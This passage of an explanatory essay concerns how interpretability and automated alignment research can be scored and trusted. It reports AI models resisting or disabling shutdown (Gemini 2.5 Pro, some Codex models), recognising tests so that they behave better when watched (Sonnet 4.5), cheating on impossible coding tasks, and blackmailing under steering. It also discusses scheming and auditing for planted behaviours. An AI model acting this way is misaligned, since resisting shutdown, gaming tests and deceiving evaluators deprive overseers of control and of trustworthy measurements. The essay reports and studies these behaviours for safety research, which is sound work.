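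Completeness therefore has an evaluator in principle, but no known method gets a useful score on a large model. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, writes that the strongest metrics researchers can think of give every existing technique "a score of precisely zero". One such test requires a model to perform as well as before when it runs on activations simulated from the explanations. Another, *causal scrubbing*, swaps in activations from other inputs wherever the explanation implies that the swap should make no difference. An agent can't use a score to improve its explanations when every candidate scores zero, so researchers use weaker tests.

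A commenter on Gao's essay doubts that full understanding is attainable, because answering even one question about a model perfectly would require showing that no hidden structure anywhere in the model invalidates the answer. Approximate answers are difficult too, partly because of *self-repair*. When researchers disable one component, others may compensate, so the experiment understates what the disabled component normally does.

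### Are features the right units?

Before researchers can explain a model, they have to divide it into parts. Each of the 26 attention heads in the published Mary and John circuit has 64 channels. Gao's group has since trained models from scratch with very few connections. A behaviour of roughly similar complexity needs only about half a dozen channels and neurons in these models, and people can often understand such a circuit fully in a day.

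That is a large improvement, but it doesn't show that channels and neurons are the right units for ordinary models, because the researchers changed the model to make its parts easier to understand. Gao expects the method can be extended to existing models. Even in the sparse models, neurons picked at random are much harder to interpret than those in the circuits the group isolated.

There may be no single correct way to divide a model, in which case there is no ground truth to find. Researchers could still score SAEs on reconstruction accuracy. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes the experience of Neel Nanda's team, which spent much of 2024 on SAEs. New designs improved the score, but the team could not tell what a lower error meant unless it reached zero. Larger SAEs also picked up concepts that smaller ones had left in the reconstruction error, so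 the list of features depended partly on the chosen SAE size.

### Does the model have a harmful disposition nobody has looked for?

An auditor who finds a harmful disposition can demonstrate it by making the model misbehave, but if the auditor finds nothing, the model may be safe or the audit may have missed something. Testing auditors on models with planted behaviours helps less than it seems to, because the auditors know there is something to find. In Marks and colleagues' auditing game, the auditors also had a dataset that included some obviously suspicious training documents. Google DeepMind points out that some winning solutions therefore amounted to an elaborate text search.

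Running the model on more inputs may not solve the problem. ARC warns that a highly intelligent system may not fall for "honey pots", situations staged to tempt it into misbehaving. Something similar has already happened with Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests fell to 0%, largely because the model had become better at recognizing tests. Anthropic's researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in its activations connected with being tested. When they subtracted this direction, the rate rose to about 8%.

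The original tests gave a clear score, but it was a poor measure of what they were meant to test. The 8% figure is not ground truth either, because the direction might contain something else that causes misbehaviour. Google DeepMind thinks this is unlikely here, but says researchers need to check for it.

### Will a finding hold for the next model?

The ground truth for this question comes too late. Researchers can repeat the experiment on a successor once it exists, but a company that wants to rely on a method needs to know before then whether it will keep working.

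The closest substitute is to test a finding on other existing models. Google DeepMind studied why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down while it was solving math problems. The model's written reasoning suggested that it was confused about whether to finish the problems or allow the shutdown. When the researchers changed the prompt to say that shutdown took absolute precedence, Gemini always complied. But Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer prompt. The explanation may still have been right about Gemini.

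Gao expects future AI to look very different from current models, and therefore wants to know why a safety method works. Nanda's team replies that if dangerous systems arrive soon, they will probably resemble current language models, and that it is hard to predict what would carry over to anything else. Nobody can settle this in advance, but researchers can at least measure how well they predict what carries over by studying an older model and then predicting results on a newer one they have not yet examined.

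### Replacing the question with a task

Nanda's team now judges interpretability methods mainly by whether they help with a useful task. A project starts from a *North Star*, a safety-related goal such as stopping future models from behaving differently in tests. The researchers then choose a *proxy task* they can attempt today, such as suppressing Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested. A proxy task is good if succeeding at it would convince them they had made progress towards the goal.

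The team's work on SAEs is good evidence for this approach. The researchers predicted that classifiers built from a few SAE features would work better on unfamiliar data than ordinary probes, but this was mostly false. SAEs also did poorly at removing unwanted knowledge from models. They were more useful for discovering things nobody was looking for, such as signals of whether a model knows facts about a person or place. These results led the team to cut back its SAE research, and it doubts it could have made that decision with any confidence from reconstruction error.

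A method can do well on a task without explaining what happens inside the model. The researchers who steered Sonnet 4.5 understood very little of what was happening inside it, and Google DeepMind solved the shutdown puzzle by reading Gemini's reasoning and changing the prompt. A method can also do well for the wrong reason. A lie detector that recognizes only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now" could get a perfect score on a benchmark and miss real strategic deception. *Balancing rigor and utility*, a review that supports the team's approach, identifies this kind of failure as the approach's main risk. The risk grows if agents do the optimizing, as *Prospects for Alignment Automation* (2025) expects. It predicts that people will automate interpretability by training against "robust downstream metrics", so the risk depends heavily on how robust those metrics are.

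Nanda now thinks the most ambitious version of interpretability is probably dead, according to Robert Wiblin's introduction to an interview. Gao disagrees, and compares using methods that work for unknown reasons to fixing software by changing settings until the problem goes away. Someone who doesn't know why the fix worked can't tell when it will fail. Gao wants researchers to build stricter measures of understanding and hill-climb on them until they have a fully interpretable GPT-1, from which they would learn how to approach GPT-2.

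Both sides want feedback from experiments, but Nanda's team would judge even ambitious work by its results on tasks, while Gao would judge it by how much of the model it explains. ARC's standard is stricter than the metrics Gao proposes, but ARC's difficulties with a 432-parameter model suggest that explaining GPT-1, which has more than 100 million parameters, will take a long time without extensive automation.

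### Splitting the question into predictions

An explanation that nobody can score as a whole may still make predictions that a program can check. For example, some researchers claimed that a single direction in a model's activations controls whether it refuses harmful requests. If so, removing that direction should make the model comply, and it does. Google DeepMind advises researchers to test predictions about behaviour. If steering with a direction makes a model blackmail people more often, that is better evidence than finding that the texts that most activate a feature all seem to be about evaluations.

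How much a successful prediction shows also depends on how researchers arrived at it. Nanda's team found features that seemed to indicate whether a model recognized a name. Steering with them could make the model invent facts about unfamiliar people, or say "I don't know" to simple questions. Many directions could disrupt a model's answers in this way, so finding one by searching for that effect would prove little. The result was more convincing because the team had not used refusals to find the features.

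Checking predictions separately does not show how strongly they support a larger conclusion together. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) imagine ten papers by AI agents, each giving evidence that the next model is not *scheming* (pursuing a hidden goal). Suppose each paper has a 20% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. But if all ten depend on the same theory of what drives a model's behaviour, and that theory has a 10% chance of being false, that chance is at least 10%.

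Bowkis and colleagues suggest a way to make a large body of research easier to check. An agent would carry out a few new studies meant to capture the whole collection's findings, and would be scored on how well a second agent could predict the collection's conclusions from those studies. People would then have much less to read. A program could calculate this score, but the agent would score as well for preserving a false conclusion as for preserving a true one.

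### Having a second agent look for counterexamples

Counterexamples to an explanation are often easy to verify. For example, one English sentence that strongly activates a feature refutes the claim that the feature is active only on Portuguese text. A second agent could search for such sentences while the first revises its explanation.

ARC's contest shows how well this kind of checking can work when there is an exact score. *A technique census of Phase 1* (2026), a participant's survey of the published entries, reports that several people found a mathematical correction made their estimates worse. Another participant traced several of these results to a sign error in the standard derivation. With the right sign, using the correction only in the last step reduced the error about tenfold, which anyone could check by rerunning the calculation.

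Disputes about what an experiment means are harder to settle. In *debate*, a proposed method for supervising AI, two models argue about a claim and a person judges the step they disagree on. Bowkis and colleagues object that a safety conclusion usually rests on many uncertain and related pieces of evidence, so there may be no single step to judge. The judge also needs enough knowledge to follow the argument. Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), doubts that a large team of ordinary crowd workers could evaluate new string theory research, even after hearing AIs debate it.

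This method can't determine whether there are counterexamples that nobody has found. Two copies of the same model are likely to miss the same ones. Bowkis and colleagues propose measuring this weakness by having one team hide errors in a collection of papers and another try to find them with AI help. The experiment would measure the detection rate, but only for the kinds of error the first team thought of.

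### Calibrating a judge on experts' verdicts

An AI judge could learn from questions that experts have already answered. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using tasks that are easy for specialists but hard for other people. Researchers could then test whether AI help brings non-specialists closer to the specialists' verdicts. Finished research projects that are too recent for a model to have seen could supply more labelled examples. In the TASTE comparison of safety proposals, current models agree with experts little more often than chance.

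ARC kept human judges for the part of its contest that a program could not score. Its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026) offer $10,000 in the first phase and $20,000 in the second for the method that "most improves our understanding". Methods that depend on finely tuned constants or incomprehensible AI-written code are less likely to win. The judges expect to start with the write-ups of the highest-scoring entries and look for the one in which new mechanistic ideas improved the results most. This uses experts' time well because the scores narrow down what they need to read.

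ARC needed this second prize because a high score in the first phase earned a prize whether or not anyone else learned how the method worked. In *A technique census of Phase 1*, one participant examined 1,405 graded submissions and found that 864 scored better than their own, nearly all of them without a published explanation.

A judge that perfectly reproduced experts' verdicts would also reproduce their mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, a substance that most nineteenth-century physicists believed carried light waves. An AI judge calibrated on those physicists would have marked down anyone who denied the aether existed. Carlsmith notes that experts disagree about which existing alignment research is good, so in that field it isn't even clear which verdicts to use.

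### Can people trust research they can't fully check?

Carlsmith distinguishes evaluating an output from evaluating the process that produced it. A reader who can't check a textbook on string theory may still trust it because of who wrote it and how. Researchers usually have good evidence that their colleagues are trying to do good research. For an AI agent, similar evidence could come from studying how its behaviour carries over from tasks people can check to tasks they can't, or from interpretability. Agents that do interpretability research would therefore help build a tool for deciding whether to trust agents, so an unnoticed error in that tool could affect other research too.

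Carlsmith also sorts research by how people evaluate it. Some work aims to raise a numerical score. Normal science relies on experiments whose results people still have to interpret, and conceptual research has to be judged almost entirely by thinking and arguing. Much of interpretability is normal science, which Carlsmith thinks people are fairly good at evaluating. The hope is to automate this kind of work first and then use it to test better ways of judging conceptual research.

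Bowkis and colleagues are more worried, even about agents that are not attempting sabotage. Training agents on human approval teaches them to avoid the mistakes that reviewers notice, so the remaining mistakes will tend to be ones that reviewers miss. Some may be mistakes a person would rarely make, such as naming a test file "scheming_test.py" and so revealing to the model that it is being tested.

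They also doubt that practice on easier tasks will solve the problem. Suppose people want an agent that can design an experiment to reveal whether a model is honest, so they train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests. The agent can learn only what those tests measure. An agent trained to predict Sonnet 4.5's results on Anthropic's original tests would have learned to predict 0% misalignment.

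Bowkis and colleagues' argument is about what happens as AI research gets harder to check. They have no measurement showing that it contains more undetected errors than human research. They cite test results, such as Claude Opus 4.7 attempting to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, but accept that many of today's errors are relatively easy to catch.

The disagreement with Carlsmith depends largely on how much harm a mistake would do. Experiments eventually corrected the belief in the aether, and they can also correct a mistaken claim about an SAE feature. But if researchers wrongly conclude that a powerful model has no harmful disposition, a company may deploy it before anyone discovers the error. Carlsmith's optimism is reasonable for most day-to-day interpretability research, while the warning from Bowkis and colleagues applies most strongly to the final judgement that a model is safe.

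### Does choosing scorable questions distort the field?

If agents make the fastest progress on questions with a score, researchers have a reason to choose those questions even when others matter more. In the comments on *A pragmatic vision for interpretability*, one critic argues that nobody could have predicted the benefits of Newton's or Darwin's work, least of all by considering only plans that would bring benefits within ten years. The critic thinks AI researchers made this mistake before, when they stopped trying to understand cognition and began to optimize "more legible metrics". *The pragmatic interpretability trap* (2026) adds that a field can't keep separate scores for understanding and practical results, because the practical score crowds out the other.

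ARC's contest may be an example, because it uses random networks, while ARC wants to understand trained ones. ARC is betting that it can later adapt the methods to each step of training. If it can't, the contestants will have made rapid progress on a different problem from the one ARC wants to solve.

Google DeepMind agrees that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but thinks too many already do. It advises researchers to explore freely for about two weeks, then look for a task that can confirm their findings, and to continue without one only as a deliberate choice. Another commenter defends this kind of work, arguing that most progress is incremental. Gao proposes stricter metrics, but results on a stricter metric may look no more impressive than older results on a weaker one, so researchers have little incentive to publish them.

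The most persuasive reply comes from how Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic works. The team explores without a fixed target and uses a task mainly at the end, to confirm what it has found. Its work on Sonnet 4.5 began when the researchers wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. Some of the directions they tried stopped the model from mentioning tests but did not make it blackmail anyone. If the team had searched for the direction that produced the most blackmail, the resulting rate would have been weak evidence of how the model normally behaves.

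A score used only for acceptance has much less influence on which questions people ask. But the team also had early access to new models and, in Google DeepMind's view, great research taste. So far, research agents have done worst at this kind of exploration, where no score shows which idea to pursue.
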